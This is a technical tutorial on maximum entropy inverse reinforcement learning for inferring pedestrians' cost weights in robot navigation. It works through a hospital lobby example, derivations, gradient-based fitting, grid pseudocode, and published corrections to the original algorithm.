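# Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning for inferring human cost functions in robot navigation

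## The problem of inferring a walker's costs from observed paths

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a statistical method for inferring, from records of how people moved, what they were trying to avoid. Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns as much of a given reward as possible, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from observed behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the method to model the routes that taxi drivers took around Pittsburgh. Roboticists later applied it to pedestrians, because a robot that shares a pavement or a corridor with people needs some account of why they walk where they do. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, and the term is more natural for walking because people put up with extra metres and tight gaps, and their choice of path shows something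 about how much they mind each.

Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital corridor meets a nurse walking towards it, with a visitor a few steps behind her about to overtake. To pass them smoothly, the robot needs to know where each is going, which it cannot see, and how each trades one inconvenience against another. The nurse might take a longer path to keep her distance from the robot, and the visitor might rather squeeze by than slow down. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) models each person as choosing the path that minimises an individual cost, for things like time and smoothness, plus a weighted social cost that depends on where the others seem to be going. The robot observes people's movements but not their costs or weights. According to the survey, a robot that guesses badly can end up in a "reciprocal dance", where it fails to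 foresee a person's move and surprises her, and the two dodge from side to side. It can also run into the "freezing robot problem", where it overestimates the uncertainty about everyone's next move, finds no safe path and stops.

### Hand-written rules

The usual approach was to write the rules of walking by hand. Helbing and Molnár's *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* treats a pedestrian as if "social forces" pushed her. One force pulls her velocity v back towards her desired velocity with strength (v_desired − v)/τ, where τ is a reaction time. Other forces push her away from people and walls, more strongly the nearer they are. Her acceleration is the sum of these terms plus some random fluctuation. Helbing and Molnár chose constants compatible with empirical data: a mean desired speed of 1.34 metres per second, a τ of half a second, and a repulsion between people that decays over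 a scale of 0.3 metres. Their simulated crowds formed lanes and took turns at a narrow door, as real crowds do. The model produces this behaviour without strategy, because it assumes that pedestrians react more or less automatically.

A geometric alternative uses the velocity obstacle, which is the set of all robot velocities that would lead to a collision if the nurse kept her current velocity. Choosing a velocity outside that set is safe, but if both parties do it they oscillate, because each swerves, finds its old course clear again and swings back. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, prevented this by having each party take the average of its current velocity and one outside the obstacle. They proved that the resulting motion is free of collisions and oscillations, and the rule needs only the other party's position, velocity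 and shape. But the proof holds only if both parties follow the rule, with shares of the effort that add up to one (half each by default). If the nurse is reading a chart as she walks and doesn't adjust her course, the robot's half of the effort may not be enough to avoid a collision.

Kabir and Mysorewala (2025) describe social forces as severely limited for complex interactions in crowds in *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots*. They also criticize reciprocal velocity obstacles for missing subtler human interactions and handling static obstacles poorly. The criticism about static obstacles is hard to reconcile with the original paper on reciprocal velocity obstacles, which includes them in its simulations. The constants in social force models are also awkward to reuse because, according to *Learning to Socially Navigate in Pedestrian-rich Environments with Interaction Capacity*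 (2022), encounters between two people and encounters between a person and a robot usually need separate tuning.

With Helbing and Molnár's constants, the repulsion is negligible at ten metres, so it cannot explain why a nurse drifts to one side as soon as she sees the robot at the far end of the corridor. She is choosing a whole path in advance. The robot needs to know how many extra steps she would accept in return for more room, and neither rule includes that number.

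### The encounter as a decision problem

We first assume the robot stands still, so only the nurse makes choices. Her *state* is the patch of floor she occupies and the direction she faces. Her *action* is her next step. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the probability of reaching each next state from each state and action, and the costs. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A *path* is the sequence of states and actions that takes her from one end of the corridor to the other, and a *demonstration* is a path that has been recorded, for example by a ceiling camera.

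A *feature* is a measurable property of a path. Two will do here: the length in metres, and the number of close passes, meaning times she comes within half a metre of the robot. Write f(path) for the list of feature values. The *cost function* turns that list into a single number, and the simplest kind is a weighted sum:

cost(path) = θ·f(path) = θ_length × length + θ_close × close passes

The θs are the *cost weights*. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use driving to explain why one would learn them from data. A driver trades off factors such as following distance, distance from the curb, speed and a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for "driving well".

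Suppose the nurse has four ways past the robot. She can walk past it closely on the left or right, a 10-metre path with one close pass, or swing wide on either side, a 10.5-metre path with no close pass.

### Why the paths do not settle the costs

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the inverse problem in 2000. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formally define it as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations, given a Markov decision process with the reward missing. The walker's full *policy*, the rule by which she picks an action in each state, can be used instead of demonstrations.

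Ng and Russell assumed that the policy was exactly optimal, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out the condition they derived. Label the actions so that a₁ is whatever the walker does in each state. In terms of a vector c that holds the cost of each state, her policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a − P_a₁)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ c ≥ 0 in every state.

P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount factor slightly below one that makes later costs count for less. The factor (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹c lists the total expected cost from each state if she keeps to her habit. The full expression gives the change in expected future cost if she departs from the habit for a single step. Optimality means that no such departure lowers that cost.

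If c is zero, the condition reads 0 ≥ 0, which is true for the nurse's habit and for walking in circles, so all behaviour is optimal. The same happens if every state has the same cost. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with noticing this first. It makes the problem *ill-posed* because the observed paths do not determine a unique cost function.

Ruling out the zero solution still leaves many cost functions that fit the observed paths. Suppose the nurse always swings wide and a metre costs 1. A close pass could cost 0.6, 5 or 500, and the wide path would still have the lowest cost. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number also leaves the ranking of paths unchanged. Suppose instead that she brushes past on half her walks. If she minimises cost exactly and a metre has a positive cost, a close pass must cost exactly as much as half a metre of walking, because only then do the short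 and wide paths tie. Preferences are unlikely to balance so finely, so she probably does not minimise cost exactly.

Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the candidate rewards. They preferred rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, and they preferred small rewards. Both rules are sensible, but they reflect the modeller's preferences and provide no information about the walker. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) still starts from the whole "feasible set" of rewards that explain the same behaviour. Separate theorems address how much additional data can shrink that set.

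### Matching averages

Abbeel and Ng asked for less than the true cost function. They looked for a policy whose average feature values equal those of the demonstrations, a requirement known as *feature matching*. The reason this is worth having takes two lines. Let the nurse's true cost be θ\*·f(path), with θ\* unknown. Then

average true cost under the model = θ\*·(average f under the model)
= θ\*·(average f in the demonstrations) = average true cost of the demonstrations.

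The first line holds because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, and the second is feature matching. Neither step requires knowing θ\* or assuming that the nurse is optimal. In the corridor, suppose that half the recorded walks pass close by and half swing wide, for an average of 10.25 metres and 0.5 close passes. If a metre costs her 1 and a close pass 2, her average cost is 11.25, and so is that of any model with the same averages. If a close pass costs her 7 instead, both average costs are 13.75.

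Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to at most one. A policy whose averages are within ε of the demonstrator's then has a cost within ε of the demonstrator's as well. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin falls to ε. Picking one policy from the collection at random at the start of each walk, with suitable probabilities, then matches the demonstrator's averages to within ε. Abbeel and Ng state that this need not recover the true reward.

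The guarantee also depends on the list of features. If the nurse prefers to keep right and no feature records the side, matching features cannot recover that part of her cost. Abbeel and Ng show that the resulting loss in performance grows at most in proportion to the largest part of the cost that the features miss.

Even with the right features, a great deal stays open. All three of these models have the same averages of 10.25 metres and 0.5 close passes:

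| Model | Brush by, left | Brush by, right | Swing wide, left | Swing wide, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Lopsided | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Even | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Ziebart and colleagues point out two ambiguities. A policy can be optimal for many reward functions, and many policies, or mixtures of policies, lead to the same feature averages. Abbeel and Ng had no method for choosing among them.

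### Copying, imitating and predicting

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Arora and Doshi distinguish two uses. One is to build a machine with an expert's preferences, such as a helicopter that flew manoeuvres learned from a human pilot. The other is to predict another agent's behaviour, such as a taxi driver's route or a pedestrian's path. Feature matching may be enough for imitation, since a robot that always passes on the left incurs the same average cost, by the nurse's own standards, as she does. But it falls well short for prediction, because if the nurse varies her side, a robot that relies on the always-left model will clear the left for her and meet her on the right half the time.

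Both uses differ from copying actions. Most of the earlier methods that Abbeel and Ng surveyed did copy actions, by fitting a direct map from states to actions without modelling costs. For comparison, Abbeel and Ng's experiments included an extreme version, a program that repeats the expert's action in any state where it has seen the expert and acts at random everywhere else. If linen trolleys were parked along the corridor walls, such a program would soon have problems, because the nurse's recorded steps would lead it into a trolley or into places with no record. A planner that has cost weights can compute new paths. A main reason to infer rewards, according to Arora and Doshi, is that a small change in the surroundings can ruin a policy but leave the reward intact.

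The case for inferring costs rests on their use in new situations, but the recordings constrain the costs least there, so the problem is again ill-posed. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that cost functions that fit the same demonstrations may differ in ways that change the best behaviour only in states the demonstrations never reached. For example, if trolleys add a metre to both wide paths, the nurse who always took a wide path will now pass close if a close pass costs 0.6, but will still go wide if it costs 500. The old recordings fit both values.

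### Entropy as a way to choose

We need a further principle to choose among the many models that match. *Entropy* measures an observer's uncertainty about what happened, given a set of probabilities. It is calculated as −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits, and is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out what happened. Under the always-left model, asking whether the nurse swung wide is enough to identify her path, so the entropy is 1 bit. Under the even model, it takes two questions, one about the width and one about the side, so the entropy is 2 bits. The lopsided model has an entropy of 1.72 bits.

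Gleave and Toyer describe the principle of maximum entropy as choosing the most uncertain distribution among those that fit the data. In the corridor, that is the even model. Unlike the always-left model, it adds no preference that the averages do not imply.

Gleave and Toyer also mention a justification based on a game. A model's score on each walk is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the path the nurse took, so lower is better. An opponent chooses her true habits from all those that fit the averages. The even model scores 2 bits whatever the opponent chooses. The always-left model scores 1 bit if she always goes left, but its score is infinite the first time she goes right. The lopsided model averages 3.32 bits if she uses only the two paths it rated at 10%. Of all the models that fit the averages, the one with maximum entropy has the lowest worst-case average score.

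That defence assumes that we know only the averages. If the recordings show the nurse keeping left every time, a model that gives both sides equal probability is poor, and the side of passing should be added as a feature. Ziebart and colleagues applied the principle to whole paths with a fixed set of features. Under the resulting distribution, a path's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises.

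## How the maximum entropy method turns observed paths into cost weights

Suppose two delivery robots stand at their charging points in a hospital lobby, and a ceiling camera records 100 people walking from the lifts to the pharmacy. A close pass again means coming within half a metre of a robot. People take three routes:

| Route | Length | Close passes | Share of walkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 m | 2 | 30% |
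| B | 12 m | 1 | 50% |
| C | 15 m | 0 | 20% |

The average walk is 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 + 0.2 × 15 = 12 metres long, with 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1 close passes. The shortest route is not the most popular, so people seem to mind the robots. But no useful cost function makes all 100 people's routes optimal, because the three routes have equal cost only if the weights on distance and close passes are both zero. The maximum entropy method instead gives each route a probability, and finding those probabilities also gives the cost weights.

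### Where the exponential comes from

Assume that movement is deterministic, meaning that each step takes the walker where she intends to go. Write pᵢ for the probability of path i, fᵢ for its list of feature values, and f̄ for the demonstrated averages, here 12 metres and 1.1 passes. The problem is then to

maximise −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢ fᵢ = f̄ and Σ pᵢ = 1.

Using the natural logarithm instead of log₂ simplifies the algebra and changes only the unit of entropy, from bits to nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

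Lagrange multipliers are the standard tool for maximising something under constraints. Each constraint gets a price, and the problem becomes one of maximising the original quantity minus the priced violations. Feature matching needs one multiplier per feature, collected in the list θ, and the requirement that probabilities add up to one needs another, μ:

L = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − θ·(Σ pᵢ fᵢ − f̄) − μ(Σ pᵢ − 1)

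At the maximum, a small change in any pᵢ leaves L unchanged, so its derivative is zero:

−ln pᵢ − 1 − θ·fᵢ − μ = 0, which gives pᵢ = exp(−θ·fᵢ) × exp(−1 − μ).

The factor exp(−1 − μ) is the same for every path. Since the probabilities must add up to one, it has to equal 1/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−θ·f) over all paths. Hence

P(path) = exp(−θ·f(path)) / Z(θ).

Z is called the *partition function*. This solution is the only maximum because entropy is strictly concave in the probabilities (its second derivative with respect to pᵢ is −1/pᵢ, which is negative) and the constraints are linear.

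Matching each feature required a multiplier, and the sum θ·f in the exponent has the same form as the cost function from the previous section, although the problem was stated without costs. Ziebart and colleagues use rewards instead, so their exponent has a plus sign. Paths of equal cost get equal probability, and each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by e, about 2.72. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that the formula holds only for deterministic environments; actions with random outcomes need a different model.

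### Solving the lobby example

With three routes, the two averages and the total give three equations for three unknown probabilities. Only one set of probabilities satisfies them, namely the observed 30%, 50% and 20%. The weights then follow from ratios of probabilities, in which Z cancels:

cost(A) − cost(B) = θ_close − 2θ_length = ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51
cost(C) − cost(B) = 3θ_length − θ_close = ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92

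Adding the two equations gives θ_length = 1.43 per metre, and substituting back gives θ_close = 3.37 per pass. The routes' costs are then 21.00, 20.49 and 21.41, so B has the lowest cost.

Dividing the weight on close passes by the weight on distance gives 3.37/1.43, so avoiding one close pass offsets about 2.4 metres of extra walking. The observed shares are consistent with this. More people take B than A, although B is 2 metres longer, because it has one fewer close pass, but fewer people take C than B when avoiding another pass adds 3 metres.

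The size of the weights now matters as well as their ratio. Doubling both weights would make no difference for an exact minimiser, but here it would change the probabilities to 24%, 66% and 11%, while leaving the exchange rate at 2.4 metres. Larger weights describe people who choose the lowest-cost route more consistently.

Feature matching alone fixed the probabilities in this example, so maximising entropy had no effect. It matters if the modeller leaves out close passes and matches only the average length, because many distributions then fit. Everyone could take B, for example, or 60% could take A and 40% C. The maximum entropy distribution gives A, B and C about 40%, 34% and 26%, with a cost of only 0.08 per metre, roughly an eighteenth of the earlier figure for the same walkers. Leaving out a feature distorts the weights on those that remain. Here, the longer routes have fewer close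 passes, and if the model can't represent that advantage, people who walk further to avoid the robots appear to hardly care about distance.

### The same weights from maximum likelihood

A statistician might have started from the exponential formula and asked which weights make the recorded walks most probable. The average log-likelihood per walk is

ℓ(θ) = −θ·f̄ − ln Z(θ).

To find its gradient, differentiate ln Z. Each term exp(−θ·fᵢ) contributes −fᵢ exp(−θ·fᵢ), and dividing by Z turns the exponentials into probabilities, so the derivative of ln Z is −Σ pᵢ fᵢ, minus the model's average features. Therefore

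gradient of ℓ = (model's average features) − (demonstrated average features).

If the model's paths are longer on average than the observed paths, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the cost weight on length is positive, so that weight should increase. At the maximum, the gradient is zero and the model's average features match the observed averages. Maximum entropy requires the same match, so both methods give the same weights.

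Gleave and Toyer reach the same conclusion through the *dual problem*. For any fixed θ, L has a largest value, and the best θ makes that value as small as possible. In the deterministic case, the largest value is ln Z + θ·f̄, which equals −ℓ(θ), so minimising it maximises the likelihood. In the lobby, the maximum entropy is 1.03 nats and the average log-likelihood at the fitted weights is −1.03. Gleave and Toyer see a practical advantage in the likelihood version, which still makes sense when the cost is not a weighted sum of features, although entropy and feature matching then no longer justify it. More recently, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also uses this likelihood, with the same difference of feature counts as its gradient.

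The second derivative of ℓ is minus the covariance matrix of the features under the model, so the curvature of ℓ in any direction v in the space of weights is minus the variance of v·f. A variance cannot be negative, so ℓ never curves upwards. This makes it *concave*, and a search that keeps climbing cannot get stuck on a lower peak. Ziebart and colleagues and *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) both mistakenly describe the log-likelihood as convex. Its negative, the loss, is convex in θ whenever the reward is linear in θ, as *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) correctly states.

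Although ℓ is concave, it may have many maxima or none. If every route crossed the same doorway once, a weight on doorways would add the same amount to each route's cost and cancel out of the probabilities, so changing that weight would not change ℓ. If nobody had taken route C, ℓ would keep increasing as both weights grew, because no finite weights make C's probability exactly zero. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights prevents this. Ziebart and colleagues note that such a penalty corresponds to allowing for uncertainty in the demonstrated averages, and they chose an optimiser with a similar effect.

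### Climbing from zero weights

Few problems can be solved by taking ratios, as the lobby example was. The usual procedure is to guess the weights and repeatedly add a small multiple of the gradient to them. If both weights start at zero, each route has a probability of one third, so the model's averages are 12.33 metres and 1.00 close passes. The gradient is +0.33 for length and −0.10 for close passes. The first update therefore makes close passes slightly attractive, which looks like a mistake.

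The table follows the search with a step size of 0.1.

| Updates made | θ_length | θ_close | Model's length | Model's close passes | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.33 m | 1.00 | +0.33, −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.033 | −0.010 | 12.18 m | 1.06 | +0.18, −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.061 | −0.014 | 12.06 m | 1.11 | +0.06, +0.01 |
| 10 | 0.079 | +0.001 | 12.01 m | 1.13 | +0.01, +0.03 |
| Fitted | 1.427 | 3.365 | 12.00 m | 1.10 | 0, 0 |

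At the start the model predicts too few close passes, because it sends a third of the walkers along each route when only a fifth actually take C. As the weight on length rises, probability moves towards the short route A, which has two close passes. After three updates the model's average number of close passes exceeds 1.1, and the gradient for close passes changes sign. The weight on close passes becomes positive at the tenth update. The gradient for each weight depends on the current values of the others, so it can point the wrong way while those are still far off.

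After ten updates the search has almost reached the weights of the length-only model, and then progress becomes very slow. In the fitted model, length and close passes have a correlation of −0.99, so raising both weights together changes the probabilities very little. The log-likelihood therefore forms a long, narrow ridge, and reaching the top takes thousands of updates at this step size. A method that accounts for curvature converges much faster. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the covariance matrix, and its first step from zero gets close to the answer, at 1.5 per metre and 3.6 per pass. Snoswell and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients.

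### Predicting a route that nobody has walked

Now the hospital removes a display stand, which opens a fourth route, D, 11 metres long with two close passes. Its cost is 11 × 1.43 + 2 × 3.37 = 22.43. That is one metre's worth more than A, so D should be exp(−1.43) = 0.24 times as popular as A. On the old scale, where A, B and C have 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, D gets 0.072. The total is now 1.072, and dividing by it gives

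P(D) = 0.072/1.072 = 6.7%,

with A, B and C falling to 28.0%, 46.6% and 18.7%.

This prediction requires no recorded walks along D. It has some walkers taking D, whereas an exact minimiser never would, because D is longer than A and has no compensating advantage. It is questionable, though, that D takes the same fraction of walkers from each of the old routes, since D resembles A and might be expected to draw mostly on A's users. The fractions are equal because the exponential formula uses only each route's cost, not its similarity to other routes.

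Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS traces they collected from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. On average, the model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time. They converted the weights to seconds, much as the lobby example converts them to metres, and found a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which penalises routes made of many short roads.

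*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a much larger test by Google researchers, reports a similar result. In nine metropolitan areas, a maximum entropy model with linear costs predicted the exact route of 45.2% of car trips, compared with 40.3% for the fastest route and 42.7% for the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The gain over hand-tuning was a modest 2.5 percentage points. Both studies also used road maps, which limit drivers to a fixed network of segments and turns, whereas someone crossing a lobby can step almost anywhere.

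### When the sum over paths is infinite

Z has three terms in the lobby example. On an open floor it has far more, possibly infinitely many, since a walker could circle a pillar any number of times before reaching the pharmacy. If the floor is divided into cells one metre wide and the walker can move to any of the four neighbouring cells, each additional step multiplies the number of paths by up to four. At a cost of 1.43 per metre, it also multiplies each path's probability weight by 0.24. The product is at most 0.96, so the combined weight of all paths of a given length shrinks as the length grows, and Z is finite.

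On a grid of half-metre cells, the same cost per metre gives 0.71 per step. Each added step multiplies a path's weight by 0.49, while the number of paths grows nearly fourfold. On any floor more than a few cells across, the total weight of paths with a given number of steps therefore grows with that number, and Z is infinite even though every step has a positive cost. Cost weights that work on one grid may be unusable on a finer one.

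The general condition uses a matrix B that has an entry exp(−cost) for every permitted step between two cells other than the goal. The nth power of B gives the total weight of all n-step paths between each pair of cells. The sum over all n converges exactly when the largest eigenvalue of B, its long-run growth factor per step, is below one. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* proves this in an appendix, although its main text reverses the inequality. The appendix also shows that the eigenvalue is below one if every row of B sums to less than one, which is quick to check. For cost functions that are linear in θ, the values of θ for which the sum converges form a convex set, so any weighted average of two such values also works.

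Ziebart and colleagues noted that Z always converges if paths have a maximum length or if later costs are discounted. They also pointed out that when every demonstration reaches its goal in finitely many steps, Z must converge at the weights that maximise entropy. However, Z can still diverge at other weights tried during the optimisation. Starting from zero weights was harmless in the example with three routes, but on a grid without a limit on path length, zero weights make Z infinite. The Google researchers saw sudden jumps in the loss when costs came close to zero. They dealt with these jumps by starting from the hand-tuned costs and choosing learning rates and stopping conditions carefully.

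Another solution is to restrict the set of paths. In Pittsburgh, Ziebart and colleagues summed over a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which was faster and limited the number of loops. The drawback, according to the Google researchers, is that a set of only about five candidate routes often omits the one the traveller took.

### The algorithm on a grid

Even with a limit on length, there are too many paths to list. A floor of 20 by 30 metres with half-metre cells has more than 10²⁷ shortest paths between opposite corners, before counting detours. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by relying on the fact that all paths through a cell share the same possible continuations. This works only if each feature of a path is a sum over its steps. Length is such a sum, and so is the number of close passes, if a pass is counted each time a step enters the half-metre zone around a robot.

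Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(−cost) over all paths from cell s to the goal. At the goal the walk is over, so Z(goal) = 1. Everywhere else, a path consists of one step to a neighbour s′ followed by a path from there:

Z(s) = Σ exp(−cost of step from s to s′) × Z(s′), summed over the neighbours s′.

Computing these values outwards from the goal is the *backward pass*. They immediately give the probability of each step:

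P(s′ | s) = exp(−cost of step) × Z(s′) / Z(s).

Multiplying these probabilities along a whole path cancels every intermediate Z and leaves exp(−total cost)/Z(start), the formula from the derivation. Choosing step by step with these local probabilities therefore gives each path the same probability as choosing a whole path at once.

The *forward pass* begins at the start cell and uses the local probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each cell in the grid. Multiplying the expected number of times each step is taken by that step's features, and summing over all steps, gives the model's average features, which are all that is needed from the model to compute the gradient.

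The lobby routes can show the numbers. Suppose A and B share their first 6 metres, including one close pass, and then fork. From the fork, A continues for 4 metres with another close pass, at a cost of 9.07, and B continues for 6 metres with none, at a cost of 8.56. The backward pass gives

Z(fork) = exp(−9.07) + exp(−8.56) = 0.000115 + 0.000191 = 0.000306,

so a walker at the fork continues along A with probability 37.5% and along B with 62.5%. At the lifts, the shared stretch costs 11.93, and exp(−11.93) × Z(fork) is four times exp(−21.41), the term for route C. So 80% of walkers head for the fork and 20% take C. The forward pass multiplies these figures: 80% × 37.5% = 30% for A and 80% × 62.5% = 50% for B.

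The pseudocode below stores V(s) = −ln Z(s) instead of Z(s). For simplicity, all its demonstrations have the same start and goal.

```
f_demo ← average, over demonstrations, of the features summed along each path
θ ← starting weights for which Z is finite

repeat
    for every permitted step s → s':
        c(s, s') ← θ · f(s, s')

    # Backward pass
    V(goal) ← 0;  V(s) ← infinity for every other cell
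    repeat until V stops changing:
        for every cell s except the goal:
            V(s) ← −log( sum over s' of exp(−c(s, s') − V(s')) )

    # Local action probabilities
    for every permitted step s → s' with s not the goal:
        P(s' | s) ← exp(V(s) − c(s, s') − V(s'))

    # Forward pass
    now(start) ← 1;  now(s) ← 0 for every other cell
    D(s) ← 0 for every cell
    repeat until almost all of "now" is at the goal:
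        D(s) ← D(s) + now(s) for every cell except the goal
        move each now(s) to the neighbours of s in proportion to P(s' | s);
            whatever is at the goal stays there

    # Gradient step
    f_model ← sum over steps s → s' of D(s) × P(s' | s) × f(s, s')
    θ ← θ + step size × (f_model − f_demo)
until f_model and f_demo are close enough
```

If the weights make Z infinite, V keeps falling and the backward pass never converges. A practical program therefore also limits the number of sweeps, and treats failure to converge within that limit as a sign that the last step in θ was too large.

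V can be read as a softened cost-to-go. In ordinary shortest-path planning, a cell's cost-to-go is the minimum over its neighbours of the step cost plus the neighbour's cost-to-go. The recursion for V replaces this hard choice of the best option with a smooth one, as Gleave and Toyer observe for the equivalent recursion in terms of rewards. In the lobby, V at the lifts is 19.80, below the lowest-cost route's 20.49, because A and C also contribute to Z.

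The logarithms prevent rounding errors. In the single-precision arithmetic common on graphics processors, numbers below about exp(−103) become zero. Without logarithms, at 1.43 per metre, the program would treat a goal more than 72 metres' walk away as unreachable. To compute the log of a sum of exponentials safely, Snoswell and colleagues recommend first factoring out the largest exponential, so that the largest remaining term is exp(0) = 1. The Google researchers also tried a ready-made eigenvalue routine for the backward pass, but it had no logarithmic version and gave accurate values only near the destination, with meaningless ones further away.

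### Running cost

The 20-by-30-metre floor has 2,400 half-metre cells and about 9,400 permitted steps between them. Each sweep of the backward pass uses every step once. If all cells update together, information spreads from the goal by one cell per sweep, so it takes at least 98 sweeps to reach the opposite corner. A backward pass therefore needs about a million elementary operations, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

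Learning the weights takes a lot of computation because, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, each update requires solving the planning problem again and recomputing the visit frequencies. Each destination also needs its own backward pass, although people with different destinations can share one set of weights, as the taxi trips in Pittsburgh did. With ten exits from the lobby, a hundred updates require a thousand backward passes.

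The Google researchers had a network of 200 million road segments and 110 million training trips. Training their final worldwide model took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, using a far richer cost function and an approximation of the backward pass that needs less computation. Two of their speedups leave the maximum entropy model unchanged. The first starts the backward pass with the cost of the lowest-cost path from each cell, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly, instead of with infinity everywhere except the goal. The lowest-cost path is one of the terms in Z, so this guess is closer to the answer, and it made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy. The second simplifies the network by merging any segment that has only one exit with the segment that follows, and by splitting junctions with unusually many exits. Together these changes made training 2.7 times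 as fast. Merging loses nothing when costs are linear, because the features of the merged segments add up.

Using a finer grid or adding speed and heading to the state multiplies the number of cells. According to *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), estimating Z is the main computational difficulty in large or continuous domains, and continuous paths generally require approximations.

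### Corrections to the published algorithm

In a paper that first appeared in 2020, Snoswell and colleagues found that the 2008 algorithm, a revised version from 2010 and most of the code that followed them compute the visit frequencies only approximately. Ziebart confirmed this to them. Errors in these frequencies carry over directly into the gradient, so the search may stop at weights that do not reproduce the demonstrated averages.

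Their proof uses an artificial environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The 2008 algorithm then assigns every state the same number of visits whatever the rewards, although the path formula it is meant to implement would favour paths through states with higher rewards. The example depends on random outcomes, which the 2008 paper had handled with a simplifying assumption. With deterministic steps and a fixed goal, the passes described above are exact once V has converged, because the product of the local probabilities along a path equals the probability given by the path formula.

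But the published pseudocode differs from those passes, and the differences can matter for deterministic movement too. It starts with Z set to one in every state, not just at the goal, so it also counts paths that stop short of the goal. It then uses the same local probabilities at every step, although a walker with a limited number of steps should choose differently when few are left.

The replacement by Snoswell and colleagues handles all paths up to a maximum length L. For every state and time step, it computes the total weight of all path beginnings that reach that state at that time and the total weight of all continuations from it. To find the probability that a path uses a given step at a given time, it multiplies the weights of the beginnings, the step and the continuations, then divides by Z. Recorded walks differ in length, and the basic version needs a separate table of continuations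 for each possible length, so its running time grows with L².

They reduce this to L by padding the paths. They add an artificial "finished" state that a path can enter at zero cost and never leave, and extend each short demonstration with stays in that state until it has length L. One table of continuations is then enough, and Z and the probabilities of the real steps do not change. In their timings, the program ran about 10 times faster on a 16-cell grid and about 100 times faster on a 64-cell grid. Their version lets a path finish in any state. For people walking to a known door, a modeller would allow the move to the finished state only from the door.

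One experiment tested whether exact gradients lead to better cost functions, using FrozenLake, a standard 16-cell grid problem, with 50 demonstrations and 50 repetitions. It measured how much value a planner loses, summed over all states, from using the learned reward instead of the true one. The loss was 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for the 2010 version. Moves in FrozenLake have random outcomes, so this large difference shows little about people who step where they intend to.

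A second experiment is closer to walking because each turn has a definite result. It used 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments. The exact algorithm predicted held-out routes better than choosing the shortest path did. The 2008 algorithm and a model with random weights both did far worse than the shortest path. This is hard to reconcile with the 2008 algorithm's success in Pittsburgh, where it beat the fastest route by more than six percentage points. A likely explanation is that Ziebart and colleagues fitted the Pittsburgh model on a restricted class of good paths, while the Porto experiment applied the pseudocode to the whole network.

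Anyone who reuses existing pedestrian code can check it on a problem small enough to solve by hand, such as the lobby with its fork. A correct program should predict that 80% of the walkers head towards the fork and that 37.5% of those take route A. With zero starting weights, the components of its first gradient should be +0.33 and −0.10.

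## Choosing how the model explains imperfect choices

Half of the 100 people in the lobby did not take route B, which has the lowest cost under the fitted weights. Under the exponential formula, this happens by chance, with lower-cost paths more likely. Other models explain the same walks differently, so fitting them gives different costs. The modeller has to choose an explanation because recorded paths alone are not enough to fully separate what people want from how they err.

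### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, look for weights that make the demonstrated path cheaper than every alternative by a margin. The margin grows with the alternative's *loss*, a measure of how far it departs from the demonstration, such as the number of map cells it visits that the teacher did not. Every path should satisfy

θ·f(demonstration) ≤ θ·f(path) − loss(path) + slack.

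The slack lets a demonstration break the rule but adds to the training loss, which is the total slack plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

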